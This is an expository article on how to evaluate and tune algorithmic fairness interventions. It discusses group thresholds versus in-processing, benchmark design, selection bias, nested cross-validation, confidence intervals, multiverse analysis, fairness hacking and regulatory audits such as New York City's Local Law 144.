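Theory suggests why. An ideal score would equal the true probability that an applicant repays, given everything the bank knows, including the applicant's group. Within each group, a threshold on this score would approve as many repayers as possible at any given false positive rate. Setting a separate threshold for each group can therefore match or improve on any fair classifier's error rates in every group, since a fairness penalty adds no information that the score lacks. Real scores fall short of this ideal, but gradient boosting on hundreds of thousands of records may come close.

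The comparison favoured the competing methods in two ways. Cruz and Hardt plotted the test results of all 1,000 models, so the best results for the competing methods include some that were good by chance, whereas the model used for thresholding was chosen on validation data. The competing methods also used more computing time. Exponentiated gradient reduction took about ten times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting, while solving the linear program for thresholding usually took a few seconds.

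In another respect, the design favoured the thresholds, because they were applied to the best of 1,000 models while each rival pairing had only 50. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model had been trained with a fairness intervention. Cruz and Hardt infer that the intervention had worked by finding more accurate scores. A simpler explanation is that more models were trained with an intervention than without one. Among the gradient boosting models, 250 had an intervention and only 50 did not. If all were equally good, a model without an intervention would be expected to come first on one task in six, and one did so on two of the five.

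The evidence is also weaker on some datasets. Results on MEPS, with 49,075 records, had wide confidence intervals, so a modest advantage for a rival method could have gone unnoticed. When only two racial groups were used, the most accurate model had a gap below 0.1 on four of the five census tasks, and below 0.01 on two. These tasks leave little unfairness to remove, so they cannot be used to distinguish good interventions from mediocre ones.

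Cruz and Hardt limit their conclusion to tabular data and equal error rates. They did not test images or text, and they acknowledge that thresholds are not optimal in some artificial examples. Applying group thresholds also requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision.

### Replies and counterexamples

Cruz and Hardt used thresholds to challenge the view that in-processing typically gives the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, but that view is still common. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) repeats it. Several experiments since 2024 are relevant to the dispute, and most of the apparent counterexamples fall outside the conditions that Cruz and Hardt tested.

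*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compared ten methods at the same maximum level of unfairness. On the health insurance task, this was a limit on how far any group's rate of positive predictions could differ from the overall rate, with sex, age and race checked separately. Only group thresholds, with an accuracy of 77.5%, and exponentiated gradient reduction, with 49.6%, met a limit of 10%. The ordinary model's accuracy was 78.8%. This extends the case for group thresholds to demographic parity.

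Group thresholds did badly when Defrance and colleagues evaluated scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. The thresholds had an area under the ROC curve of about 69.5%, compared with 81.2% for both the ordinary model and a method that penalises unfair scores during training. Part of this drop occurs because turning scores into yes-or-no decisions discards the ranking among cases that get the same answer. The distinction between scores and decisions still matters to a bank whose loan officers see the scores, since group thresholds leave those scores unchanged.

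A more fundamental objection is that the labels themselves may be biased. Defrance and colleagues also trained models on people's biased guesses about the results of 856 school pupils and evaluated them against the actual results. Methods that had a better trade-off when judged by the guesses did worse when judged by the actual results. Choosing the most accurate model, as Cruz and Hardt do, could therefore favour the one that best reproduces a bias in the labels. However, the dataset is small, and the actual results may also reflect bias.

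Other researchers have tried to remove the need to know a person's group. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) trains a linear classifier on a model's outputs and includes a version that does not use the person's group. *CAFP* (2026) runs the model twice for each person, once with each value of the protected attribute, and averages the predictions. This works only if the attribute is an input to the model, and it does not remove the effect of related attributes such as postcode.

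*A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 methods and found post-processing the least effective. On celebrity photos, the equalized odds difference was 0.05 after removing images from over-represented groups and between 0.52 and 0.58 for the three post-processing methods. This does not directly contradict Cruz and Hardt, because those three methods alter the input image, for example by adding a patterned border, and none of them sets group thresholds. The amount of tuning behind each result also varied, because the study used the default settings from each method's own paper and adjusted them where a dataset was new to the method.

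Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested group thresholds on untuned models. The thresholds reduced the demographic parity difference in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been above 0.2, but increased it in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been below 0.05. These increases were small, at most 2.2 percentage points. The four models that started below 0.05 would have met a relaxed constraint with r = 0.05 without any adjustment.

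Some of the failures occurred because Narla set thresholds on the training records. A random forest predicts those records almost perfectly, so the thresholds suited scores that new people would not get. On student grades, these thresholds raised a random forest's gap from 0.235 to 0.363, while thresholds set on held-out records lowered it to 0.007. Cruz and Hardt avoided this problem by using validation data.

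Narla's accuracy losses also combine the effects of two changes. The original models used a standard threshold, while the new thresholds were chosen both to limit unfairness and to maximise balanced accuracy. In one lending dataset, the share of borrowers predicted to default rose from under 4% to about 40% in every income group. Unprocessing to maximise balanced accuracy would have separated the effect of the fairness constraint from that of the new goal.

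The last apparent counterexample is the software package *FairML* (2024). In its tests, combining in-processing and post-processing did better than using either alone. This is compatible with Cruz and Hardt's results on three of their census tasks, where they applied thresholds to a model trained with a fairness intervention. The *FairML* result would contradict theirs only if the combination also did better than applying thresholds to the most accurate available model.

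### Separate searches for every method

The Fair Fairness Benchmark used one batch size per dataset, and Ganesh and colleagues showed that this choice affected its ranking of methods. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) instead tuned hyperparameters separately for each method on each dataset. They compared ordinary training with 13 methods on seven image datasets, including photos of faces and of skin conditions. They ran between 100 and 200 trials for each combination of method and dataset, and the benchmark used over 10,000 hours on A100 graphics processors.

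Tan and colleagues compared four optimisers (the rules by which training turns errors into weight updates), six batch sizes and four model sizes for ordinary training, using five measures of accuracy and fairness on each dataset. The choice of optimiser caused the largest variation in 23 of the 35 comparisons. Starting from a network already trained on other images generally improved accuracy, but did not reliably narrow the gap between groups.

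Their results on UTKFace, a face dataset, show how a badly tuned baseline can make other methods look more effective than they are. With SGD, a common optimiser, ordinary training had an accuracy gap of 3.30 percentage points between white and non-white people, and all 13 methods had smaller gaps in the main comparison. With Adam, another common optimiser, the gap from ordinary training was 2.26 points, and only four methods had smaller gaps. A study that tuned the new methods but kept SGD for the baseline could have reported that all 13 improved on ordinary training. The gaps from ordinary training varied by about 0.6 points between runs, so some of these differences are uncertain.

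Tan and colleagues conclude that most fairness methods do not reliably outperform well-tuned ordinary training. The table shows some of the methods and the number of datasets, out of seven, on which each had better average results than ordinary training. For the two medical datasets, accuracy here means the area under the ROC curve.

| Method | What it does | Higher accuracy | Smaller accuracy gap | Both |
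|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | Randomly rotates, shifts or otherwise alters training images | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| FSCL | Teaches the network to represent images of the same class similarly across groups | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| GapReg | Penalises a fairness gap during training | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| GroupDRO | Gives more weight to the group with the highest loss | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| LAFTR | Uses an adversary to hide group membership | 4 | 2 | 2 |

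Tan and colleagues recommend RandAugment because it improved accuracy without harming either group. In their abstract, they also say it consistently improved parity, but the accuracy gap grew on five datasets because the better-served group gained more. By these counts, the evidence for improving both accuracy and equality is stronger for FSCL than for RandAugment.

The conclusion also depends on the fairness metric. GapReg beat ordinary training on both demographic parity and equalized odds on six of the seven datasets. On celebrity photos, it cut the demographic parity difference between men and women from 32.8 to 24.1 points and lowered accuracy by about one point. Tan and colleagues selected GapReg's configurations by accuracy in each group, so tuning for demographic parity might have reduced that difference further.

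The statistical test showed few clear differences between methods, but it has little power with seven datasets and 13 methods, including ordinary training. At the usual 5% level, two methods' average ranks would need to be about seven places apart for the difference to be statistically significant.

Tan and colleagues' tests of OxonFair, a post-processing toolkit, give some evidence on whether Cruz and Hardt's result extends to images. OxonFair improved equalized odds on three of the six datasets it could handle and worsened them on the other three. These tests are less direct than Cruz and Hardt's because they did not compare methods at the same remaining gap.

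### Equal searches with unequal selection rules

Tan and colleagues gave every method a full search but selected configurations by different rules, so the comparison was not completely equal. For ordinary training, they chose the configuration closest to the best accuracy seen in each group. For the other methods, they first looked for configurations that improved on this baseline in both groups, and chose the one with the smallest accuracy gap between them. If there were none, they looked for one that narrowed the gap by raising accuracy for the worse-served group while lowering it for the other.

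On HAM10000, a dataset of skin lesions, changing the selection rule reversed a ranking of methods. The table shows the area under the ROC curve and the gap between younger and older patients, in percentage points.

| Method | Highest overall score: area | Highest overall score: gap | Benchmark's rules: area | Benchmark's rules: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.3 | 5.3 | 88.4 | 4.1 |
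| GroupDRO | 89.0 | 4.3 | 87.7 | 5.0 |

GroupDRO did better than ordinary training on both measures when the two methods used the same simple rule, but worse on both under the benchmark's rules. These differences are within the variation between runs, so neither ranking is reliable.

Selection on the validation set also misled the researchers about some methods. DFR, which retrains only a network's last layer, improved accuracy for both groups on all seven validation sets but on only two of the seven test sets. RandAugment improved accuracy for both groups on all seven validation sets and all seven test sets.

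The comparison with large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, is even less equal. Tan and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 with a fixed question for each dataset and no training on the task, so these models had far more general training but no tuning. On UTKFace, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters was more accurate than ordinary training (97.3% against 92.8%) and had a smaller gap (0.9 against 2.3 points). On celebrity photos, where the task was to recognise wavy hair, its gap was also smaller, but its accuracy was only 74.0%, against 86.6% for ordinary training.

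Larger versions of a model were not reliably fairer. Averaged over five datasets, the gap for Gemma 3 was 10.5 points with 4 billion parameters, 2.1 with 12 billion and 3.2 with 27 billion. For LLaVA-1.6, the gap rose with every increase in size, from 3.9 to 7.3 points. Wording the question differently might change these results, just as using a different optimiser changed the results for the smaller networks.

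### What equal tuning could mean

The simplest definition of equal tuning is an equal number of trials, which Cruz and Hardt used. It favours slow methods, because each of their trials uses more computation. It also favours methods that search internally, such as grid search reduction, which trains many models with different penalties in one trial. Finally, it favours methods with few hyperparameters. With three values for each hyperparameter, four hyperparameters have 81 combinations and seven have 2,187, so 100 trials can cover the first grid completely but less than 5% of the second.

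Equal computing time favours fast methods and efficient software. In the time that exponentiated gradient reduction needs for 50 trials, an analyst could train about 500 ordinary gradient boosting models. If the accuracy of configurations varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the best of 500 will be about 0.4 points more accurate than the best of 50. Equal computing time suits a bank with a fixed budget, but it is less suitable for finding out how good a method can be, since faster software could change the ranking even if the method stayed the same.

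Searching the same range for every method favours those whose best settings lie inside it. The scale used for sampling also matters. Tan and colleagues searched GapReg's penalty strength uniformly from 0.01 to 5, and less than 2% of that range lies below 0.1. If a dataset needed a strength of 0.05, most random trials would be far too strong. Choosing ranges separately for each method avoids this, but it favours the method the researchers know best, which is often their own.

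A result is more convincing if it holds even when equal tuning is defined in a way that favours the losing method. In Cruz and Hardt's comparison, the slower methods had as many trials as group thresholds and more computing time, yet group thresholds still matched or beat them. In the image benchmark, LAFTR took about 46% longer per round than ordinary training, so with equal computing time it would have had only about 103 trials for every 150 of ordinary training. LAFTR had no consistent advantage even with a similar number of trials, so it would be unlikely to gain one with equal computing time.

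## Practices that separate choosing from measuring

Most errors in the previous sections arise because researchers use the same score to choose a configuration and to report its fairness. Several practices separate these steps. They require extra data, more computing time or a commitment to earlier decisions, and none of them makes up for having too few people in a group.

### A written rule and an untouched test set

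An analyst can write down how she will choose a configuration, follow that rule on the validation set, and then use the test set once. For the bank's six configurations, the rule might be:

1. Choose the most accurate configuration with a validation disparate impact ratio of at least 0.8.
2. If none reaches 0.8, choose the one with the highest ratio among those with an accuracy of at least 0.70.
3. Run the chosen configuration once on the test set and report its accuracy, disparate impact ratio and equalized odds difference.

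This rule selects configuration 5. The untouched test set removes selection bias from tuning, and the written rule keeps the analyst from running configurations 1, 5 and 6 on the test set and only then deciding how much accuracy to give up.

Setting aside a test set leaves less data for training and tuning, which hurts most when one group is small. The practice fails if the analyst changes a setting after seeing the test result. The selection rule can also give a poor result, for example if every configuration that meets the fairness limit approves nearly everyone. The analyst should then report that result and label any later attempt as exploratory.

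### Nested cross-validation

Small datasets can't easily spare a test set. Nested cross-validation lets every record serve for testing without letting any record influence the choice of the configuration that it tests:

1. Divide the data into five outer folds with the same mix of groups and outcomes.
2. Set one outer fold aside.
3. On the other four folds together, run ordinary five-fold cross-validation for every configuration and choose one by the written rule.
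4. Train the chosen configuration on all four folds.
5. Record its decisions on the fold from step 2.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for each of the other outer folds.
7. Calculate the fairness metric from all the recorded decisions together.

Nested cross-validation removes the error that Cawley and Talbot measured, in which researchers tune once on all the data and then cross-validate with the settings fixed. It also takes more computing time. The grid of 60 configurations from the first section needs 300 training runs for ordinary five-fold cross-validation and 1,505 for the nested version.

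Nested cross-validation can make estimates much more precise. On German Credit, it tests models on all 110 good credit risks aged 25 or under, compared with about 16 in a 15% test set. This lowers the standard error of the group's true positive rate from about 11 percentage points to about 4.4. The real uncertainty is usually somewhat larger than 4.4 points because the five models share most of their training data.

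Step 7 matters for metrics that ignore the sign of the gap. For a model that treats both age groups equally, noise alone would make the average of five absolute gaps, one per fold, about 8.5 points. A single absolute gap calculated from the pooled decisions would average about 3.8 points.

The result describes the whole tuning procedure, not one model. Each round can produce a different configuration, and if the chosen intervention factors differ widely across the five rounds, tuning is unstable on this dataset. To get a model to use, the analyst runs step 3 once more on all the data. That model has not been tested, and it is trained on 25% more data than the ones she did test.

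Nested cross-validation fails if information leaks between the folds, for instance if the analyst calculates the weights for reweighing from the whole dataset before splitting it. It also fails if she runs it for ten methods and reports only the best one, because she is then using the outer score to choose.

### Repeated splits and intervals for the chosen configuration

A single split can give a good result by chance, as in the *D-Hacking* experiments by Black and colleagues. Repeating the entire procedure, including the tuning, on 20 random splits shows how much the result depends on the split, but it requires 20 searches instead of one.

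Results from repeated splits still need a confidence interval to show how far the measured gap could be from the gap in the whole population. With a 15% test set, each person appears in an average of three out of 20 test sets, so the 20 scores are not independent. An interval based on their standard deviation divided by √20 is therefore too narrow, and running more splits narrows it further even though the data include no new people.

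For one test set, the usual 95% interval for a gap in selection rates is

measured gap ± 1.96 × standard error of the gap

Suppose configuration 6, which had a test ratio of 0.89, approved 45% of 800 people in group A and 40% of 200 in group B. The gap is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.039, so the interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.13. The bank can't rule out either equal approval rates or a gap of 13 points.

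The interval has to come from data that did not influence the choice. In the example with 50 equally unfair configurations, an interval around the winner's measured gap would run from −0.08 to just under 0.10 and miss the true gap of 0.10.

An interval can also be wrong because its formula does not suit the data. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) examines audits that use regression to test whether an insurer's prices depend on race. The usual formula for standard errors assumes that prices vary at random around the regression line, but a pricing algorithm always gives the same customer the same price. Correcting the formula changed standard errors by a factor of up to 2.6, in either direction. In quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers, the standard test for proxy discrimination, where another variable stands in for race, flagged none of the insurers. The corrected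 test found a statistically significant effect for all 34, and for 16 of them the effect also exceeded the threshold for a substantial one. The data covered postal areas, not individual customers, so Huang and Hooker treat the results as an illustration, not a verdict on any insurer.

They also object to treating a non-significant gap as proof of fairness, because a small enough sample will make almost any gap non-significant. They instead use equivalence testing, which drug regulators use to check that a generic drug works like the original. A model passes only if the data show that its gap lies within a tolerance set in advance. At the 5% level, the 90% interval for the gap has to fit inside the tolerance. For configuration 6, that interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.11, so it would not pass with a tolerance of 0.10, although its measured gap is half that size. Huang and Hooker's protocol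 has a third outcome, "insufficient information", for samples too small to support a verdict.

### How many people the smallest group needs

Suppose the bank wants to know the gap in true positive rates to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. If group A is large, nearly all the noise comes from group B, and the number of repayers it needs from B is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / h² = 3.84 × 0.70 × 0.30 / 0.05² ≈ 323

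Here p is B's true positive rate and h is the desired precision. Only 40% of group B repaid, so the test set needs about 807 people from B. B makes up a fifth of all borrowers, so the bank needs about 4,000 people in its test set, four times as many as it has. Halving h to 2.5 points would quadruple these numbers. On German Credit, even nested cross-validation with all 110 young good risks gives a precision of only about 8.6 points.

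Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an audit procedure on simulated patient data covering 16 diseases and 15 social attributes, such as insurance status. They counted how often each attribute showed a statistically significant gap. These counts had a correlation of 0.56 with the size of the gap, and 0.78 with the size of the gap divided by the smallest gap the sample could reliably detect. A list of significant gaps therefore partly reflects which groups are large enough for a gap to be detected.

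The minimum usable group size depends on the test, but some groups are too small for any test. If a model refuses half of all applicants, it will refuse everyone in a group of four about 6% of the time by chance, so no result for that group can reach the 5% level. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates such limits for different group sizes and refusal rates. In simulations for *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a gap of 15 points was detectable in about 9% of runs with five people in the group and about 95% of runs with 120.

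The same paper recommends calling a group "unresolved" when the sample is too small, and reporting its size, its raw gap and the smallest gap the test could have found. Collecting more data or pooling similar groups may help. Otherwise, an auditor needs other evidence, such as which attributes the model uses and how they relate to group membership.

### Metrics that did not guide the choice

An analyst who tunes on the disparate impact ratio can also report equalized odds difference and balanced accuracy. This takes almost no extra work and can expose a model that improved the tuned metric in an undesirable way, such as the OmniFair models that gave everyone the same prediction. Yet nearly half of the studies on reducing unfairness rely on a single metric, according to earlier research cited in *I think this is fair* (2025).

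A second metric calculated from the same data gives only limited protection against selection bias, because many fairness metrics rise and fall together. Researchers should therefore calculate the extra metrics on the test set too.

Results on a second fairness metric can also be hard to interpret. Some fairness metrics conflict by definition, so a worse score on the second need not mean that the intervention failed. The analyst should explain beforehand why each metric matters for the decision. If she picks the second metric after seeing the results, she is still selecting based on the results, only at a different step.

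### Whole curves instead of one point

Researchers who report the Pareto front do not have to defend a single trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Reporting the front also makes it harder to favour a method by choosing the one point where that method performs best.

A front drawn from validation scores is still likely to look better than it will on new data, because each point on it beat configurations with similar accuracy partly by luck. The analyst should use the validation set to choose the configurations, which for the bank are 1, 2, 5 and 6, and then plot all four with their test scores. Configuration 2 should stay in the plot even if it does worse than configuration 5 on both measures on the test set, because drawing a new front from the test scores would select for luck again.

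Group thresholds reduce this problem because a single model can supply the entire curve, as in Cruz and Hardt's comparison. Each point still needs an uncertainty interval, because two curves that look separate may overlap once the intervals are plotted. More points also mean more comparisons, so one method will often seem better at some point by chance.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a formal test of whether the data show that another algorithm is at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and strictly better in one of these respects. The test allows for limited data and for outcomes that are known only for some people, as when a lender sees repayment only from the applicants it approved. A plot of the best models found so far can't establish this, because it leaves out uncertainty and any algorithms that nobody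 tried.

### The multiverse of design decisions

These practices all deal with choices the analyst knows she is making. Many others, such as how to group ages or which records to drop, may never appear in a tuning grid. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) makes these choices explicit with multiverse analysis, a method from psychology. The researcher lists the plausible options for every decision, runs the analysis with every combination and reports the whole distribution of results.

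Their example predicts whether Americans under 65 with incomes below $30,000 have public health insurance. The fairness metric is the equalized odds difference between racial groups, which here means the largest gap between any two groups. They varied nine design decisions:

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Attributes left out of the model | None, race, sex, or both |
| Racial groups left out of the training data | Five choices, from none to all but the two largest |
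| Scaling of numerical attributes | Yes or no |
| Age | Exact, or one of three ways of grouping it |
| Income | Exact, or one of three ways of grouping it |
| Coding of ordered categories | One column each, or a single number |
| Type of model | Logistic regression, elastic net, random forest or gradient boosting |
| Stratification of the split | None, by outcome, by race, or by both |
| Cutoff for the final decision | A score of 0.5, the lowest 10% or the lowest 25% |

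Multiplying the numbers of options gives 61,440 combinations, which Simson and colleagues call universes. Stratification means dividing the data so that the training and test sets have the same mix of outcomes, races or both. The last two cutoffs represent a programme that can help only a fixed share of people.

The fairness score covered its full possible range, from 0 to 1. Its correlation with accuracy was only 0.19, so accuracy was a poor predictor of fairness. Simson and colleagues then divided the variance in fairness among the decisions and their combinations. Stratification alone accounted for 37.5%, the cutoff for 8.1%, and the interaction between the two for 31.3%. No other decision or combination reached 1%.

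The cutoff and the type of split interacted strongly. With the 10% cutoff, the average equalized odds difference was 0.99 with splits stratified by outcome and between 0.21 and 0.25 with any other kind of split. An analyst who studied one decision at a time would have missed the interaction.

Surprisingly, the way the data was split mattered much more than the type of model. Very small groups are a likely reason. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the records, and the metric takes the largest gap between any two groups. If only one person from a group in the test set has public insurance, that group's true positive rate is either 0 or 1, and this one prediction can determine the whole model's score. Each stratification method puts different people in the test set, so the variance attributed to stratification may partly reflect which few people ended up there. Simson and colleagues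 repeated the analysis with five random seeds, and stratification stayed important, but that would happen whether the effect came from the method itself or from those few people.

Running a full multiverse analysis takes a lot of computation, but a sample of the universes can be enough. The researchers' estimates of each decision's importance from a random 1% of the universes (about 614) had a correlation of 0.996 with the full results. The correlation between the rankings was only 0.53, so a small sample is enough to identify the few decisions that matter most but not to rank the rest.

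### Twenty-eight scores for one model

In a second study, Simson and colleagues kept the models fixed and changed only how they measured fairness. They compared either all racial groups separately or White people with everyone else. They either included or left out the groups missing from the training data. They also used one of seven test populations, such as everyone, only US citizens or only people in Los Angeles. These choices give 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 ways to evaluate the same predictions.

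For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest of the 28 fairness scores were at least 0.9 apart. For 5.80%, the scores covered the full range from 0 to 1.

One model with a typical amount of variation shows how this happens. Its equalized odds difference was 0.64 on the full test data with every racial group separate. With the same predictions, leaving out the two smallest groups, which make up a third of one percent of the data, lowered the difference to about a third, and comparing White people with everyone else lowered it to 0.02.

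The 94.51% figure shows how much freedom an evaluator has if nobody specifies the evaluation in advance. It does not mean that nearly all the models were unfair. A score near 1 can come from a handful of people in one small group, and averaging over groups can produce a score near 0 even when the model treats them very differently.

Simson and colleagues warn analysts to "strictly avoid merely selecting the combination" with the best fairness score. If the noise were independent, the best of 61,440 equally fair combinations would look better than its true value by up to 4.7 standard errors, according to the approximation given earlier. Simson and colleagues also say that nobody should search the 28 evaluations for the most flattering one. The results should show which decisions need a closer look, and the final choice should also rest on practical and ethical reasons.

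One suggestion for researchers who lack the resources for the full analysis is to evaluate a finished model in several ways, which requires no new training, and publish all the scores. The approach still depends on which decisions are listed. Someone who wants a particular result can leave out inconvenient options, and a careless researcher may not think of them.

### Two kinds of fairness hacking

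Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, describe two ways to deliberately get a desired result. An analyst can keep the same fairness metric and add or remove sensitive attributes until the result suits her. She can also keep the attribute fixed, try several fairness metrics and report only the one that suits her. Unlike ordinary p-hacking, both methods can be used either to find discrimination or to find none, because a company may want to find none while its critics may want to find some.

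In one illustration, 100 simulated people have 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes, and an algorithm treats everyone alike. Some attributes still show a gap by chance. With ordinary 95% intervals, about 50 of the 1,000 would look like evidence of discrimination.

The standard remedy is to widen the intervals according to the number of comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted error rate by that number, so with 134 attributes, 5% becomes 0.037%. Meding and Hagendorff applied this correction to MEPS, the medical survey, with a model that predicts how much care people use. The table shows the gaps between racial groups in percentage points.

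| Metric | Gap | Ordinary 95% interval | Corrected for 134 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | −12.1 | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to 9.3 |
| Error rate | −6.4 | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to 0.4 |
| Selection rate | −8.4 | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |

All three gaps are significant before the correction, but only the gap in selection rates remains so afterwards.

The correction protects against false alarms, but a company can also use it to hide a real gap, because each additional attribute widens the interval for race. Few of the 134 attributes have anything to do with discrimination law. If the analyst had named only three beforehand, such as race, sex and age, the interval for the error rate would have been about −10.9 to −1.9, and the gap would have stayed significant. Because the result depends on which attributes are included, Meding and Hagendorff want researchers to fix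 the list before the analysis and justify it on ethical and legal grounds.

Other remedies for p-hacking apply to this first kind of fairness hacking. Researchers can label unplanned comparisons as exploratory and report whether a gap is large enough to matter in practice as well as whether it is statistically significant. Meding and Hagendorff also suggest that journals require sound statistics for fairness metrics, as many already do for other tests. When they wrote, they knew of no standard fairness software that calculated confidence intervals by default.

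These remedies do much less against hacking across metrics. The metrics measure different things, so their results can conflict even with unlimited data, and wider intervals can't resolve the conflict. In another simulation, Meding and Hagendorff made the algorithm far less accurate for one group than for the other. Several metrics showed a significant gap, but average odds, base rates and selection rates did not.

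The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were more likely than white people to get a medium or high risk score. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both statements could be true because the groups had different recorded rates of reoffending. The case shows how easily each side could find a metric to support its position, though Meding and Hagendorff do not accuse either of hacking.

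Meding and Hagendorff recommend choosing the metric in advance and defending the choice with an argument about justice. They are less sure about reporting every metric, which can reveal hidden moral assumptions but can also leave readers with a dozen contradictory results and let a company point to whichever it prefers. In the MEPS data, four of 12 metrics suggested a bias against white people and eight a bias against Black people. Meding and Hagendorff want researchers who report every metric to explain why they set some aside.

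### What D-Hacking recommends

Black and colleagues address companies and regulators. At a minimum, they want companies to check fairness with the methods already used for accuracy, including cross-validation and confidence intervals. Their other proposals are meant to limit what a company can do with the results.

Companies would have to record every analysis they ran before choosing a model and a dataset for the audit, with exploratory tests listed separately. A regulator who knows that a company tried 500 models can judge a gap of 1 point more sceptically than if it had tried five. But the company writes the record itself and may leave out tests run on an engineer's own computer. Even a complete record doesn't show how large the selection bias is, because the bias depends on more than the number of models tried.

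Pre-registration goes further, because the company would commit to its test procedure before running it. Black and colleagues concede that pre-registration has important limitations outside experiments. Researchers register an experiment before its data exist, but a lender may have studied its loan records for years and could register a test it already knows its model will pass.

Two evaluation studies from November 2026, neither of them about fairness, show other problems with registering analyses in advance. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) discloses that one of its analyses was registered a day after the result was known, in a document that said the result was not yet known. The error could be traced because the study's records are public, which would not be possible with a private company's records. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) lists 147 amendments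 to its registered plan. Logging amendments is better than hiding them, but readers have to work out which ones were made after someone had seen a result.

Black and colleagues also support a proposal for regulators to test models on hypothetical people whose data the company has never seen, much as regulators test banks against hypothetical crises. This "discrimination stress-testing" is meant to prevent a company from tuning its model to the test set. Black and colleagues acknowledge that developers have overfitted hidden test sets before. A company that can submit many versions and see each score can find a model that suits the hidden data. Regulators could refresh the hidden data regularly or use several test sets.

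Hypothetical applicants also have no real outcomes. A regulator can compare a model's approval rates across groups, but it can't calculate a true positive rate without deciding which applicants would have repaid.

Their last proposal is that companies selling one model to many customers give those customers a simple tool to test its fairness on their own data, labelling a small sample by hand if necessary. This would help with models that are fair in one place and unfair in another, though a small sample will only reveal large gaps.

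### Who has adopted these practices

Some researchers have begun to choose their fairness tests in advance. Before running any model, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, published the hypotheses, exclusion rules and statistical tests for a study of how language models treat Iraq's regional and religious communities. They know of no earlier fairness benchmark for language models that did this. They also calculated the smallest effects they could detect. Assuming that a model answers only one of the two requests in 15 of 50 matched pairs, it would have to favour the same group in about 84% of those 15 pairs for the test to detect a difference reliably.

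Registering an evaluation plan makes it transparent but can't fix flawed test items. In one project, a review of a first set of 58 test items found that 24 of 25 groups of items failed at least one check, for example because the wording gave away what the test was looking for. A plan registered with those items would still have measured the wrong thing.

Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, label every analysis as planned before all runs, planned before a later part of the study, or exploratory. They kept models, records and decision thresholds fixed and changed only numerical settings, such as how many digits the computer keeps. In an exploratory analysis of one language model and two types of tabular model, lower-precision settings changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose confidence interval contained the pass mark, and none of the other 43. They then set a rule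 in advance for a larger language model and found the same pattern, with changes in 2 of 5 such verdicts and none of the other 15.

One of those changes, the switch to eight-bit numbers, lowered the larger model's demographic parity difference between men and women from 0.057 to 0.042, below the study's tolerance of 0.05. But it also raised the share of people selected from 45% to 54%. When Zhang and Chu compared the two versions at the same number of selections, the eight-bit version also failed. They propose that auditors declare their groups, tests and numerical settings before scoring anyone.

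The largest body of evidence on auditors' practice comes from New York City, where Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit since July 2023. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. The law defines the metric as each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so companies have little room to search for a more favorable one. But for tools that give scores, the law counts everyone who scores above the median as selected, which may not match how an employer uses the scores.

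The law leaves other choices open. It sets no minimum ratio, and audit firms told earlier researchers that its wording lets companies cherry-pick. Most of the audits reported no violation of the four-fifths rule, but Gerchick and colleagues show that many tools could violate it once one accounts for applicants whose sex or race is missing from the data. Some employers and auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, which erased the record that Black and colleagues want companies to keep. In December 2025 the state comptroller called enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

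Insurance regulators in Colorado and New York State require firms to show that their pricing does not discriminate. Huang and Hooker criticise the regulators' proposals for treating the test, the sample and the correction of any problem separately. They argue that a firm should commit to all three before it starts. A standard for assessing and treating bias under the EU's AI Act was still a draft in November 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page from DIN, Germany's standards body. The draft covers bias from algorithm design choices as well as from data, so the final version could require companies to document how they tuned a model.
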